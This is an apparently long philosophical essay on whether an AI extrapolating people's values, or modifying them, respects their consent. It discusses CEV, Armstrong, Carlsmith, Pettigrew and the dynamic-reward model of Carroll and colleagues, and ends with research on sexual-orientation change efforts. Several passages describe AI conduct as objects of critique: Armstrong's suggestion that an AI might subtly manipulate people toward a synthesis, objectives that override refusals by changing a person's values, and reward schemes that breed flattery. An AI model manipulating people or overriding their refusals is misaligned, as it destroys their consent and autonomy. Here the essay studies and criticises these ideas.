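| Long | Short | Neither |

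Three invented people show what these patterns mean for consent.

After a week's thought, Nora decides that much longer study would help her judge medical risks, so she names the long procedure. After a century's thought, she still endorses it. The long procedure is therefore the only stable one, and the AI arrives at it whichever procedure it starts with. This is the best case for the clause, because the result doesn't depend on which procedure the programmers tried first. But the programmers still drew up the list, and adding a third procedure might have changed the result. The actual Nora also hasn't agreed to any of this, since only her idealised selves have named a procedure.

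Two extrapolation procedures are stable for Owen. After a week of study, he thinks a century of it would turn him into someone he has no reason to trust. He wants the AI to stop extrapolating at a week, and he wants surgeons to accept his refusals. After a century, he thinks the earlier Owen was too ignorant to know what he was turning down. He endorses the long procedure and would let surgeons overrule him. An AI will stay with whichever procedure it starts with, and that procedure will determine whether it tells surgeons that they must respect his refusals.

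The starting point therefore decides what happens to Owen, and he never consented to it. His idealised selves didn't choose it either. Each came into being after the choice and approved of it, which is at most retrospective endorsement by a hypothetical person. Asking which of them is the better judge doesn't help, because they disagree about what makes someone a good judge of this.

Tess has no stable procedure. After a week of study, she is curious and wants the AI to use the century. After a century, she believes that so much study estranged her from the people she loves, and she wants the AI to use the week. The AI therefore alternates between the two for as long as it runs. In Yudkowsky's terms, her volition is muddled about the method that was supposed to resolve such conflicts.

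A finer choice of procedures might help Tess. Suppose the AI can extrapolate her for any length of time t between 0 and 100 years, and F(t) is the length that the resulting self names. If F is continuous, meaning that a slightly longer extrapolation never changes the answer abruptly, there is at least one stable length, where F(t) = t. This is because F(t) − t can't be negative at t = 0 or positive at t = 100, so it must equal zero somewhere in that range. But the AI may not find a stable length by repeatedly switching to the length that the last self named. If F(t) = 100 − t, then 50 years is stable, but an AI that starts at 20 years will alternate between 80 and 20 forever. F may well not be continuous either, since one book or bereavement in the thirty-first year could change Tess's mind completely.

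With a finite list of procedures, repetition at least ends in a loop, but real values may never reach one. A commenter on *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a forum post about self-referential tests of convergence, argues that human values are probably adaptations to an environment that includes society. If so, they would keep changing as society does, without any meaningful endpoint.

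Yudkowsky allows the AI a fallback, though he offers it for conflicts between different people's volitions. If extrapolating to a medium distance doesn't produce agreement, the AI may try one other order of evaluation. If that also fails, it should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense. He deliberately limits the search because he thinks trying many definitions until one suits the programmers would be gerrymandering.

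### Carlsmith on self-approval

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) argues that stability is too easy to achieve to be a sign that a procedure is right for a person. If Carlsmith could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips, he could probably do it so that you would describe the process as seeing the light, since you would now want paperclips and the process would have set you to pursuing them.

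Carlsmith is discussing *idealizing subjectivism*, not consent. On this view, something is valuable relative to you if and only if, and because, you would value it after some kind of idealisation. He has been drawn to the view, but he asks which kind of idealisation it requires. One could make a robot cleverer without changing its values if its code stored the goal "maximise paperclips" in a separate slot. But people's values are mixed up with their beliefs and habits, so nobody can compare an idealised Ruth with a separate record of Ruth's values to see whether idealisation preserved them.

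Perhaps one could choose a procedure without consulting her attitudes, for example by giving everyone full information, which Carlsmith finds the most appealing option of this kind. But a fully informed version of him might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and he imagines this "galaxy Joe" recommending a universe of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons the present Joe can't follow. The order in which people learn things could also matter. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may call it brainwashing before reading it and will call it a revelation afterwards, and full information doesn't settle which description is right.

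Using the procedure that a person now prefers comes closer to the spirit of CEV's clause. But people can be as conflicted about procedures as about anything else. This approach also gives Ruth's opinions about procedures authority over all her other opinions. If she learned that her favourite procedure for reflection would make her give up singing, she might sensibly reject the procedure. The approach also assumes she can't be wrong about the procedure, though someone could happily choose one that locked in his errors before he had learned much.

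The remaining option is to use the procedure that her idealised self would prefer, which Carlsmith compares to using the best voting system to elect the best voting system. Adding checks doesn't remove the circularity. He imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with ten more approving each step, but sees no reason to stop at ten copies or a thousand years.

Carlsmith concludes that at some point people have to choose who to be, and can't just try to match an ideal self that already exists. One of his friends was distressed that the friend's own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. Idealised selves can advise him without having authority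 over him.

If that is right, a forecast can't replace Owen's choice between the short and long procedures, because that choice would help make one of them right for him. The main doubt is whether people are so unfinished. Carlsmith allows that some may already be committed to a way of working out their values, much as a seed is set to become a certain tree. For them, a good enough prediction would find an answer that already existed, though that answer wouldn't be consent.

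### Armstrong's ordering of meta-preferences

Stuart Armstrong's research agenda is designed to stop these loops. *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an episode of the Future of Life Institute's AI alignment podcast, presents the agenda as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring goals from behaviour. The AI does most of the inferring, using assumptions its designers supply. An earlier post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, states the goal as extracting a consistent reward function from one person's inconsistent preferences.

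Armstrong begins with the small comparisons people make in their heads, such as wishing they were rich rather than poor, and gives each one a weight. To find comparisons a person hasn't yet made, he would ask short hypothetical questions that don't take them far from their ordinary state of mind, since a long interrogation might create preferences. This method extrapolates much less than CEV does. He doesn't present the result as an ideal, and for a selfish person it would be selfish.

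*Meta-preferences*, or preferences about one's preferences, then raise or lower the weights. Armstrong arranges them so that each refers only to preferences below it, which prevents circular references. A higher preference doesn't automatically override a lower one. For example, a vague wish to conform to some formal standard needn't override a strong love for a particular person. Ruth's wish that her deference shouldn't count would reduce the deference's influence by an amount that depends on how much she cares.

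People may also have wishes about the synthesis itself. Armstrong's standard method combines these wishes first, and the result changes how it treats everything else. He keeps a standard method as a base so that the process always produces an answer and no preference can increase its own weight. For example, "I want a simple moral system" is a simple preference, so a rule that favoured simple preferences would strengthen it. "I want complexity in my values" is also simple, so it could weaken itself if it led to a rule that favoured complex preferences.

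Tess would get an answer from this method, but only because a designer had decided which of her wishes could change the procedure and by how much. Armstrong acknowledges that the method, starting from a small number of arbitrary choices, constructs a person's utility function rather than discovering one. A commenter on the agenda adds that once the designers have fixed the procedure and the model of the person, the AI has no further "actual preferences" to check its answer against.

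Armstrong thinks almost everyone tends, at least weakly, to reject values because someone has imposed them. This still causes trouble because it comes close to rejecting whatever a synthesis produces. If an AI told people "this is what you really prefer", they would almost inevitably answer "no!". He suggests involving people in building the synthesis so that they are more willing to accept it. He also suggests that designers who are confident the result is safe might want the AI to subtly manipulate people towards it.

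A reader objected that anyone who discovered the manipulation would rebel harder and trust the AI less. A simpler problem is that improper pressure invalidates a patient's consent, and here the AI would be manufacturing the agreement that was supposed to show the synthesis was acceptable. Involving people openly is much better, but some of them will still say no.

### Refusing extrapolation altogether

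Suppose Ruth refuses extrapolation and wants the AI to go by what she says, never by what it thinks she would say. In the notation above, she names a procedure with no extrapolation, which we can call 0. This procedure is stable for her because the actual Ruth names it. Her refusal binds the AI if it starts at 0, but if it starts with any other procedure, her refusal binds only if her idealised self upholds it.

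If we start elsewhere, Ruth's refusal has no force of its own. An idealised Ruth may uphold it if she cares about it, but she can set it aside if she doesn't, and the actual Ruth has no further recourse. On an autonomy account of consent like Renzo's, the refusal should bind the idealised Ruth rather than depend on her approval, at least where the decision is the actual Ruth's to make.

But a refusal can also rest on a mistake. Ruth might refuse because she thinks extrapolation involves brain surgery, and a short explanation would change her mind. The stability of 0 also proves no more than any other self-approval. Anyone stubborn enough to reject all advice will also reject advice to be less stubborn. Ruth could even lose her say by refusing. If the AI then acts for humanity on everyone else's extrapolated wishes, she will still live with the results. The AI could count her stated wishes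 instead, but that would give her a different kind of vote from other people's.

It also matters what Ruth is refusing. If she objects only to the AI acting on a model of her, it can consult the model to see whether she would uphold the objection without yet doing what she objects to. But if she objects to the AI making the model, it can't check without making one. Similarly, a doctor can't run a genetic test on a patient who has declined one in order to find out whether she would really mind.

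Yudkowsky briefly considers people like this, imagining an AI that learns to predict humans and then predicts that they wouldn't want a mere machine without an immortal soul to predict them. In that case, he writes, the attempt to construct a CEV will fail early, visibly and harmlessly. He thinks this needs no special rule, because CEV already lets people's extrapolated volitions replace the AI or shut it down.

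This would stop the AI from running the world against humanity's considered wishes. For anyone who objected to the prediction itself, though, it comes too late to be harmless, because the AI learns of the objection by predicting them. It also depends on what extrapolated humanity wants, so Ruth could refuse alone and the AI would carry on. When a reader asked what happens if someone disagrees with the CEV, Yudkowsky replied that it has no moral authority and that he would be under no obligation to change his own opinions to match it. That leaves Ruth free to think the AI is wrong, but it gives her no way out of what the AI does. (A rule that gave her actual refusal a veto would be a different proposal.)

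A LessWrong exchange about death shows how a predicted conversation could replace a real one. One commenter was frightened by an AI that would ignore people who said conquering death wasn't a priority, and wanted it to ask them why. Another replied that the AI could simulate years of teaching them to reason better. If the simulated person then wished the AI had started work on conquering death at once, it could grant that wish. This would save time, and perhaps lives, but the AI would only have simulated the conversation that the first commenter wanted it to have with people.

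### Models detailed enough to be people

Some people may refuse extrapolation out of concern for someone other than themselves, because an accurate model of Ruth, for example, might need so much detail that it became a person. Readers often raised this with Yudkowsky, who answered that people already imagine one another without creating anyone, and that CEV doesn't need perfect predictions. The AI might be able to predict with 99% confidence that, under a perfect extrapolation, between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree on some proposition, even if it couldn't predict any individual's vote. That might be enough for what he calls emergency first aid.

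He admitted that a ban on sentient models could limit accuracy about individuals or introduce systematic bias. It might also block extrapolation on particular moral questions, such as what counts as a sentient simulation. He deferred the problem, writing "Ask me again about this problem in a year".

Statistics about humanity are much less useful for questions about consent. A surgeon who knows that 80% of people would let surgeons overrule them in an emergency still doesn't know whether Ruth would. The AI would need a closer model of Ruth, which is the kind most likely to be a person.

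If the simulated Ruth is a person, she has her own claim to be asked whether she wants to exist, spend fifty years studying ethics for someone else's benefit, and stop existing when the AI has its answer. Nobody asked her, and she couldn't have agreed before she existed. The actual Ruth's permission wouldn't obviously cover her. The simulated Ruth also has no more power than an ideal adviser to consent on the actual Ruth's behalf.

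### Are several endpoints good enough?

Yudkowsky knew that different starting points might lead to different self-consistent results. The AI could survey them and predict what humane philosophers would think of each, in case one stood out as best. If several acceptable endpoints remained, each best by its own standard, his response was "okay. Whatever", as long as people ended up in a nice place to live. He added that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window may also change the whole future. In a 2008 forum comment, he said the AI should keep the acceptable endpoints open and not try to decide between them itself.

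Carlsmith has some sympathy with this. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes, and his possible idealised selves may agree on a lot while disagreeing about the rest. He expects very few of them to want him to spend his life eating bricks. Armstrong hopes that the many arbitrary choices in his method won't matter much. He argues that even a poor approximation of what people want should rule out obvious disasters, such as an AI that ends all human relationships because they are sometimes painful.

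Arbital applies similar tolerance to the person with circular pizza preferences. The AI could predict what that person would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular. If the prediction varied widely with how the AI explained the circularity, the AI could do something simpler, such as letting the person choose.

*The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a forum post that denies that all human values converge on one endpoint, focuses more on who sets the standards. It suggests analysing how large the "fingerprints" are that an AI's creators leave when they decide what counts as a human value. It also notes that the meta-preferences that end up governing the galaxy might come from Mechanical Turkers, people paid to do small online tasks.

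If every stable procedure for Owen required surgeons to accept his refusals, the AI wouldn't need to know which procedure was right. But his two procedures disagree about that, though both might lead to pleasant worlds. If the AI adopts the permissive one and a surgeon operates while Owen protests, telling him that he would have approved after a century of extrapolation is a poor answer, because he would have objected if the programmers had extrapolated him for only a week.

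Keeping acceptable outcomes open would often favour the stricter procedure, because a surgeon can usually operate later but can't undo an operation. This doesn't work if Owen's appendix has burst, because he will die if the surgeon waits. The AI then has to act on one of the two procedures, and Owen's idealised selves can't tell it which.

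## When a change alters a person's values, whose judgement counts?

Owen and Tess changed their minds only inside a model. A superintelligence could also change actual people, and some of those changes, called *value-changing modifications*, would alter the preferences a person uses to judge the change.

Suppose an AI can offer Ruth four treatments. She judges each one beforehand, and she would judge it again afterwards, with whatever values the treatment had given her.

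| What the treatment does | Ruth before | Ruth after |
|---|---|---|
| Ends her stage fright | Wants it | Is glad she had it |
| Makes her suspicious of her friends | Refuses it | Wishes she hadn't had it |
| Replaces her love of singing with contentment in a quiet life | Refuses it | Is glad she had it |
| Makes her far more ambitious | Wants it | Wishes she hadn't had it |

The treatments for stage fright and suspicion are easy to judge because Ruth gives the same verdict before and after the change, though the AI should still ask before it treats her stage fright. The other two are hard because her verdicts conflict, so the AI has to disregard one of them. A change of sexual orientation could fall into any of the table's four rows. Someone altered as an embryo has no earlier verdict to put in the table.

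The ambition treatment produces muddle, as in Yudkowsky's banana example. Ruth will complain about the AI's choice whether or not it gives her the treatment.

The singing treatment produces the reverse. If the AI leaves Ruth alone, she will be glad that she still sings, and if it treats her, she will be glad that she stopped. Her two verdicts contradict each other, but she would not complain in either case. An AI that looked for muddle by predicting complaints would therefore find nothing wrong with either course. This case is more dangerous for consent because the AI could treat Ruth against her will and expect her to be glad.

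### Experiences that change the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *personally transformative* if it changes a person's values. In her 2014 book she also describes *epistemically transformative* experiences, which teach people something they couldn't learn any other way. Becoming a parent is her standard example of both. Richard Pettigrew, who spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, describes the resulting problem: his values at the time might favour staying childless, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting.

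The problem also affects policy. In 2008 Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued that governments may "nudge" people, steering their choices without forbidding any, if the nudge makes them better off "as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes Paul and Sunstein's later worry that this test often gives the wrong answer when a nudge leads to a transformative experience. People approve of the nudge afterwards, but only because it changed their values. For example, a government that nudged people into parenthood might cite their contentment as evidence that they were better off, but the same people might also have been content if it had nudged them to remain childless.

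A stricter test would require people to approve of the change both before and after it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, attribute this condition to Pettigrew. The test would stop the AI from giving Ruth either the singing treatment or the ambition treatment. She has asked for the ambition treatment, so her future regret would limit what she can have done to herself. That may be sensible for a government, which can leave people to choose without a nudge, but it is more intrusive if only the AI can provide the treatment.

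CEV asks what Ruth would want if she "knew more", which sometimes helps. If Ruth refuses the quiet life only because she wrongly expects to be bored, she has made the same kind of mistake as Fred did about the boxes. But she may answer that she never expected to be bored, and that she just doesn't want to become someone who is content without music. In that case, she still refuses even though she has the relevant facts.

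On Paul's view, Ruth still doesn't know what a quiet life is like for someone who loves it. The AI could teach this to a model of Ruth only by giving it the experience, which would replace the values that made her refuse. The model that "knows more" would then be the treated Ruth, who approves. If the AI instead kept the model's love of singing intact, the model would never fully learn what the quiet life is like. So adding knowledge either leaves the two verdicts in conflict or lets the later self decide. Fred's case didn't raise this difficulty, because he wanted the diamond both before and after he learned which box it was in.

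The treated Ruth isn't clearly better informed than the untreated Ruth, either. She knows what contentment is like, but she may have lost her sense of why singing mattered. An adviser who had lived both lives would face Sobel's problem of the serial adviser.

### A promise against one's later self

People who expect their values to change sometimes try to bind their later selves. In a well-known example from Derek Parfit, a young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think of him as someone else. In middle age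 he asks her to revoke the document.

Both men have a preference about consent. The young one wants his later change of mind not to count, and the older one wants it to. Learning more about land reform might not make them agree.

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, held that being the same person over time consists in physical and psychological continuity, which comes in degrees. He thought an earlier self's commitments may bind a later self less when the links between them are weak. This seems to favour the older Russian, since he shouldn't lose his land because of a promise that was in effect another man's. But it also favours the wife if she refuses him, because she made her promise to the young man and the older one may not be entitled to release her from it.

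Parfit's view raises a problem for both of Ruth's verdicts, although he wasn't discussing modification by an AI. If the treated Ruth would be only weakly linked to the present one, Ruth's permission for the ambition treatment is partly permission to do something to somebody else. Her thanks to the AI after the singing treatment would likewise be partly somebody else's, and they couldn't waive a claim that belonged to the Ruth who refused. Someone who rejects Parfit's view can say that Ruth is the same person throughout, so her permission covers her own future. Even then, her later thanks are only retrospective endorsement.

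### Weighing earlier and later selves

Perhaps neither the earlier nor the later self should decide alone. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew argues that a person facing a choice that could change their values should use a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. He recommends treating oneself as a kind of collective whose members have different values.

To see how this works, suppose that Ruth before the singing treatment scores staying as she is at 10 and changing at 4. After the treatment, she would score staying at 2 and changing at 9. Let w be the weight of the earlier self, so that the later self's weight is 1 − w. Then:

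- Staying is worth 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w.
- Changing is worth 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w.

Changing wins if 9 − 5w is greater than 2 + 8w, that is, if w is less than 7/13, or about 0.54. With equal weights, changing wins by 6.5 to 6, even though Ruth refuses it.

This calculation assumes that a point on the earlier Ruth's scale is worth the same as a point on the later Ruth's. Nothing in either Ruth's preferences guarantees this. We could halve the later Ruth's scores to 1 and 4.5 without changing what she prefers or the relative strength of her preferences. Changing would then win only if w were below 7/19, or about 0.37, and with equal weights Ruth would stay as she is. Comparing the two scales requires a standard outside both sets of preferences, such as a measure of how happy each Ruth is, and people disagree about what that standard should be.

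Even under a good standard, an AI that can design the later self could override almost any refusal by making that self want the change strongly enough. The treated Ruth prefers changing by 7 points and the untreated Ruth prefers staying by 6. If the AI adjusted the treatment so that the treated Ruth preferred changing by 70 points, staying would win only if the untreated Ruth had more than 70/76 of the weight, or about 92%.

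The calculation also counts the treated Ruth's low opinion of staying, although she will never exist if Ruth stays. Carroll and colleagues describe a different approach, from the philosopher Krister Bykvist, in which each possible future self judges only the outcome it lives in. This reverses the result for Ruth. If she stays, her later self will still love singing and will presumably still score staying at 10, so staying is worth 10 whatever the weights. Changing is worth at most 9. The answer therefore depends on whether a self who exists in only one outcome gets to judge the other, which can't be determined from the scores.

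Someone must also choose the weights. The earlier Ruth might want nearly all the weight for herself, while the treated Ruth might say that the earlier one has had her turn. Carroll and colleagues note that a person who reassesses the weights at each decision could end up with inconsistent plans. They also doubt that the weights can be kept separate from the preferences, because Ruth's score of 4 for changing may already include how much she cares about the wishes of a contented later self. They consider Pettigrew's theory significant progress, but report that it didn't persuade Paul either.

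Pettigrew offers the average as a guide for people making their own choices. It could be a good guide for Ruth, because it would make her take seriously a person she might become. But if the average favours changing and she still refuses, that shows at most that she has chosen badly. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) notes that philosophers have discussed at length what changing preferences mean for rational choice, but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy.

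### A formal model of changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues, AI researchers at Berkeley, study the same problem from the AI's side. They start with the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI acts in steps. Each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward, and the AI looks for the policy that earns the most in total. In the usual version, a single reward function represents what the person wants.

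In their *dynamic reward* version, the person can be in various cognitive states, written θ. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions can move the person from one θ to another. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates things, so a change of θ might be a change in values, beliefs or mood. The researchers call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under the reward function of every state the person could reach.

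The main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. Ordinary Bob values being shown one at −100 per step and being left alone at 10. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who values being shown more at 100 per step and being left alone at −100. Ordinary Bob would object even on behalf of a future Bob who believed the theories. Bob would therefore refuse the change beforehand but endorse it afterwards.

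Suppose the AI adds up Bob's rewards, judging each step by the state he is in at the time. Over H steps, leaving him alone gives a total of 10H. Converting him gives a reward of −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100(H − 1) − 100. With two steps, leaving him alone gives the higher total, 20 compared with 0. With three, converting him gives the higher total, 100 compared with 30, and the difference grows with each additional step.

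The researchers prove a more general result for cases in which an AI can change a person once and irreversibly. If the best average reward is higher with the change than without it, then over a long enough period every optimal policy makes the change. This matters for a superintelligence that plans for the far future, because if a refusal counts only as a one-off cost, enough years of later contentment will outweigh that cost, however large it is.

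One reply is that Bob should have scored the conversion much lower, in proportion to how long it would last. Carroll and colleagues answer that believing Bob could then raise his scores, and ordinary Bob could lower his again, without end. This is the same problem of the two scales, except that both selves can now exaggerate their scores.

They compare eight possible objectives for an AI, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts. Besides Bob, they consider Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. Once he became one, he would regret the change. The table shows what the best policy does under each objective if Bob starts out as his ordinary self.

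| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Converts Bob? | Pushes Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each moment | Yes, given three or more steps | No |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves who would have existed without the AI | No | Yes |
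| Myopic reward | The present self, looking one step ahead | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | One self, chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each moment, but the AI may not alter how the person's evaluations develop | No | No |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | No | No |

Final reward constrains the AI least, because earlier objections don't count. In Derek's case, the AI can even choose which version of him judges the outcome. It keeps him writing until the last step and then stops encouraging him, so the Derek who looks back is the ambitious one, who thinks it was all worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual practice of training language models on people's ratings of finished answers resembles this objective and may help explain why the models flatter people.

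Real-time reward adds up satisfaction across a person's selves, so it can override a refusal that they all share. In the researchers' example, the original self and the changed self both prefer that the AI leave the person alone. The changed self scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20, while the original self scores both options lower. The AI influences the person anyway, because the changed self's second choice earns more than the original self's first.

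Under initial reward, the AI respects ordinary Bob's refusal. But if Bob is already a believer when the AI starts, it will keep him one, and if he recovers, it will convert him back. It treats everyone, including people who never asked for this, as the young Russian wanted his wife to treat him. It makes Derek a poet and keeps him at it, however miserable he becomes. The researchers count this as a failure. That seems right once Derek wants to stop, but it is less clear that an AI should refuse to help him start, since he knows that poetry won't make him happy and wants it anyway.

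The two objectives that leave both men alone do so by forbidding nearly all influence. Under constrained real-time reward, doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of the examples. The researchers proposed both this objective and ParetoUD, which is slightly more flexible. ParetoUD allows a policy only if every self the person could become considers it at least as good as inaction. It then excludes any policy for which another allowed policy is better for some self and no worse for the others. This extends Pettigrew's before-and-after test to long sequences of actions.

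ParetoUD can permit some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and all of Taylor's possible selves agree that remaining undecided would be worst. The AI may therefore push Taylor towards either career. But it chooses between them arbitrarily, and the model doesn't require it to ask Taylor. Taylor might well agree that either career is better than indecision and still resent having an AI choose which one.

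Both cautious objectives also need a baseline of what would happen if the AI did nothing. This is hard to define even for an app that recommends videos. It may have no useful definition for an AI that already shapes the whole world, because "doing nothing" could mean anything from shutting down to carrying on as before.

Carroll and colleagues classify CEV as a privileged reward, because it judges everything from the standpoint of one idealised self (or, for humanity, one idealised collective). They don't object to this if someone can identify the correct self, but they argue that it can't be identified from the numbers alone. They illustrate this with a second story that has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once energised she favours it, even for times when she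 is tired. Many people would side with ordinary Bob and with energised Diana, but no general rule based only on the rewards and how they change can support both judgements.

Consent might explain part of the difference. If Diana had told the trainer last week to ignore her excuses, it would have her permission, whereas Bob never gave any. But the model can represent a person's wish about being changed only indirectly, by giving influence a high or low reward. The researchers acknowledge this limit and suggest letting people evaluate the move from one reward function to another. That would add preferences about consent to the model, but these can change along with everything else in θ, so the question of whose preferences count would remain.

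The idealised self of CEV is also one that no actual person could become. Carroll and colleagues mostly restrict themselves to reachable states, but they note that if ParetoUD included an unreachable one, the AI would need that self's agreement too before it acts. An idealised Ruth would then have a veto alongside the actual Ruth, but no power to overrule her. This role is much weaker than the one CEV gives her, and probably safer.

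More recent work focuses on how an AI may change people's preferences rather than whose preferences it should satisfy. The workshop paper *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats alignment as governing how preferences develop. It divides preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. This division helps in Diana's case, because her tiredness affects what she wants this evening but probably not what she values. It helps less in Ruth's, because singing is part of her identity and the treatment would replace it.

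Kanwal and Tran want changes in people's values to be, among other things, "reflectively endorsed" and protected against manipulation. Requiring endorsement raises the question of which self must endorse the change. Protection against manipulation is more promising, because it concerns how a change comes about, and the AI can be held to it before anyone has changed. They also stress that asking people what they prefer can alter their answer. In a well-known experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate. An AI that asks Ruth whether she wants a treatment may therefore influence her answer, and an AI that can predict the effect of each wording could choose one that leads her to agree.

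### Fred, Steve and predictable regret

Yudkowsky relies heavily on regret. He suggests people may not want their extrapolated volition to do things in their name that their future selves will predictably regret. He also describes a safeguard in CEV: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". His main example is Fred's decision to kill Steve, which would horrify a less hateful Fred.

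Fred wants to kill Steve and would later regret it, but he approves of losing his hatred both now and later. He already hopes to become a "celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody. Yudkowsky adds that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after he learned that celestial beings are a myth. So the loss of hatred belongs with Ruth's stage fright, among the easy cases. The later Fred's regret counts against the killing because the present Fred wants to become the man who would feel it. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, this regret would seem as straightforward as Fred's regret at choosing the wrong box.

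The example is also too easy because Steve's life is at stake. Nearly everyone would stop the killing for Steve's sake, whichever version of Fred they thought should prevail. The test would be fairer if Fred only wanted never to speak to Steve again.

The rule against predictable regret works well in the easy cases among Ruth's treatments. It allows the AI to treat her stage fright and forbids it to make her suspicious of her friends. It gives conflicting results for the ambition treatment, because a treated Ruth would regret having it, but an untreated Ruth would regret that the AI turned her down. Yudkowsky's principle that the AI should listen more carefully for "no" than for "yes" favours declining. Declining seems tolerable if Ruth can ask again later or become more ambitious in the ordinary way.

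The rule doesn't prevent the singing treatment, because the treated Ruth regrets nothing. It gives the AI no reason to treat her either, and Yudkowsky's safeguard covers people who object now as well as people who will object later. But he doesn't make a present objection decisive. He writes that a person's immediate decision counts for something in their extrapolated volition, but it may be outweighed if their future self "would predictably shriek in horror" at it. A treated Ruth might well be horrified that she could have spent her life chasing applause, and if that horror counts, the treatment itself produces the evidence against her refusal.

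Now suppose Steve killed Fred's brother, and Fred believes it would be a betrayal to stop hating Steve. If the hatred went away, Fred would feel relieved and want to talk to Steve. This Fred doesn't wish he were less hateful, so the clause "were more the people we wished we were" gives the AI no reason to discount his hatred. But fifty years of simulated growth might remove it anyway, and the later Fred would regret the decades of silence just as the original Fred would. A test based only on later regret treats the two men alike, even though only the original Fred wanted to change.

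Yudkowsky gives a reason not to treat the earlier self's judgement as final. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many would be horrified by the end of slavery, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. Few people today think that this horror should have prevented either change. But most of those who would have objected were never made to approve. They died, and later generations grew up with other views. The example is therefore a good argument against letting past generations restrict later ones, but it doesn't show that it would have been acceptable to change the objectors' values against their will.

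Yudkowsky also guesses that CEV's successor will include a Bill of Rights, which might bind humanity forever, "even if we change our minds later". Humanity would then be binding its future self as the young Russian did, except that nobody could revoke the document. Yudkowsky leaves this choice to extrapolated humanity, explaining that people might rather destroy themselves than let certain things happen. That is a reason to forbid the worst outcomes no matter which self approves of them. It wouldn't help Ruth, because becoming a contented woman who no longer sings isn't one of the worst outcomes.

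## What would extrapolation say about changing a person's sexual orientation?

Sexual orientation is a harder case than Ruth's. Her four treatments are imaginary, and nobody else in her story cares much whether she sings, but many people have tried to change their sexual orientation, often under pressure from those around them.

Suppose an AI had a safe treatment that reliably changed whom a person was attracted to (no such treatment exists), and four people heard about it. Daniel is gay, lives in a town that despises gay people, and wants to be straight so that his neighbours will leave him alone. Eli is gay and wants to be straight for religious reasons. Joan is a lesbian who refuses the treatment but would be perfectly content if she had it. Leo is attracted only to women and would like to be attracted to men as well.

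### What present-day attempts do

A task force of the American Psychological Association (2009) found that no study from 1999 to 2007 was good enough to show whether attempts to change sexual orientation work or are safe. It thought such attempts were unlikely to reduce people's same-sex attractions, and noted that some people had been harmed. *Reckoning with Our Past and Righting Our Future* (2024), a task force report for the journal *Behavior Therapy*, calls such attempts discredited and links them to serious negative effects. In the 1970s and 1980s, the journal had published articles testing or endorsing them.

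The research behind this consensus is still fairly weak. Lefevor, Rosik and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination of the Impact of Self-Initiated Sexual Orientation* that most studies ask people to remember past attempts, many recruit through organisations with a position on the issue, and few have a comparison group. They tried to do better with a politically and religiously mixed research team and a preregistered analysis plan. They surveyed 315 current and former members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints in 2022 and again in 2024. In 2022, 43 of them were trying to reduce or change their same-sex attractions, or had stopped within the past year. These attempts could include avoidance, self-control, religious practice and counselling.

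Two years later, the researchers found no sign that trying had changed anyone's orientation. On a seven-point scale, same-sex attraction had risen by an average of 0.04 among those who had been trying and fallen by 0.03 among the others. Those who had been trying scored about two points higher on a 27-point depression scale, a modest difference, and no higher for suicidality. The study can't show that trying to change caused the depression. Few participants had been trying, nearly everyone in the sample was white, and only 57% of those who took the 2022 survey took the second one.

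Researchers disagree more sharply about suicide. A study of a nationally representative American sample found that people who had gone through change efforts had twice the odds of ever having considered suicide. Sullins (2022), in *Absence of Behavioral Harm Following Non-efficacious Sexual Orientation Change Efforts*, objected that the study hadn't checked whether the suicidal thoughts or the change efforts came first, and reanalysed data on 1,518 people. Meyer and Blosnich (2022), in a commentary with the same title, call his solution flawed.

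Some people report that they changed. Sullins (2024), in *What Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Change*, studied 72 very religious men who had completed change efforts, 23 of whom reported a shift from mainly homosexual to mainly heterosexual attraction. The men were volunteers describing themselves. Sullins (2026), in *Sex Differences in Reported Effectiveness and Psychosocial Effects*, studied 183 people who had all already reported a change, so the study can't show how often attempts succeed.

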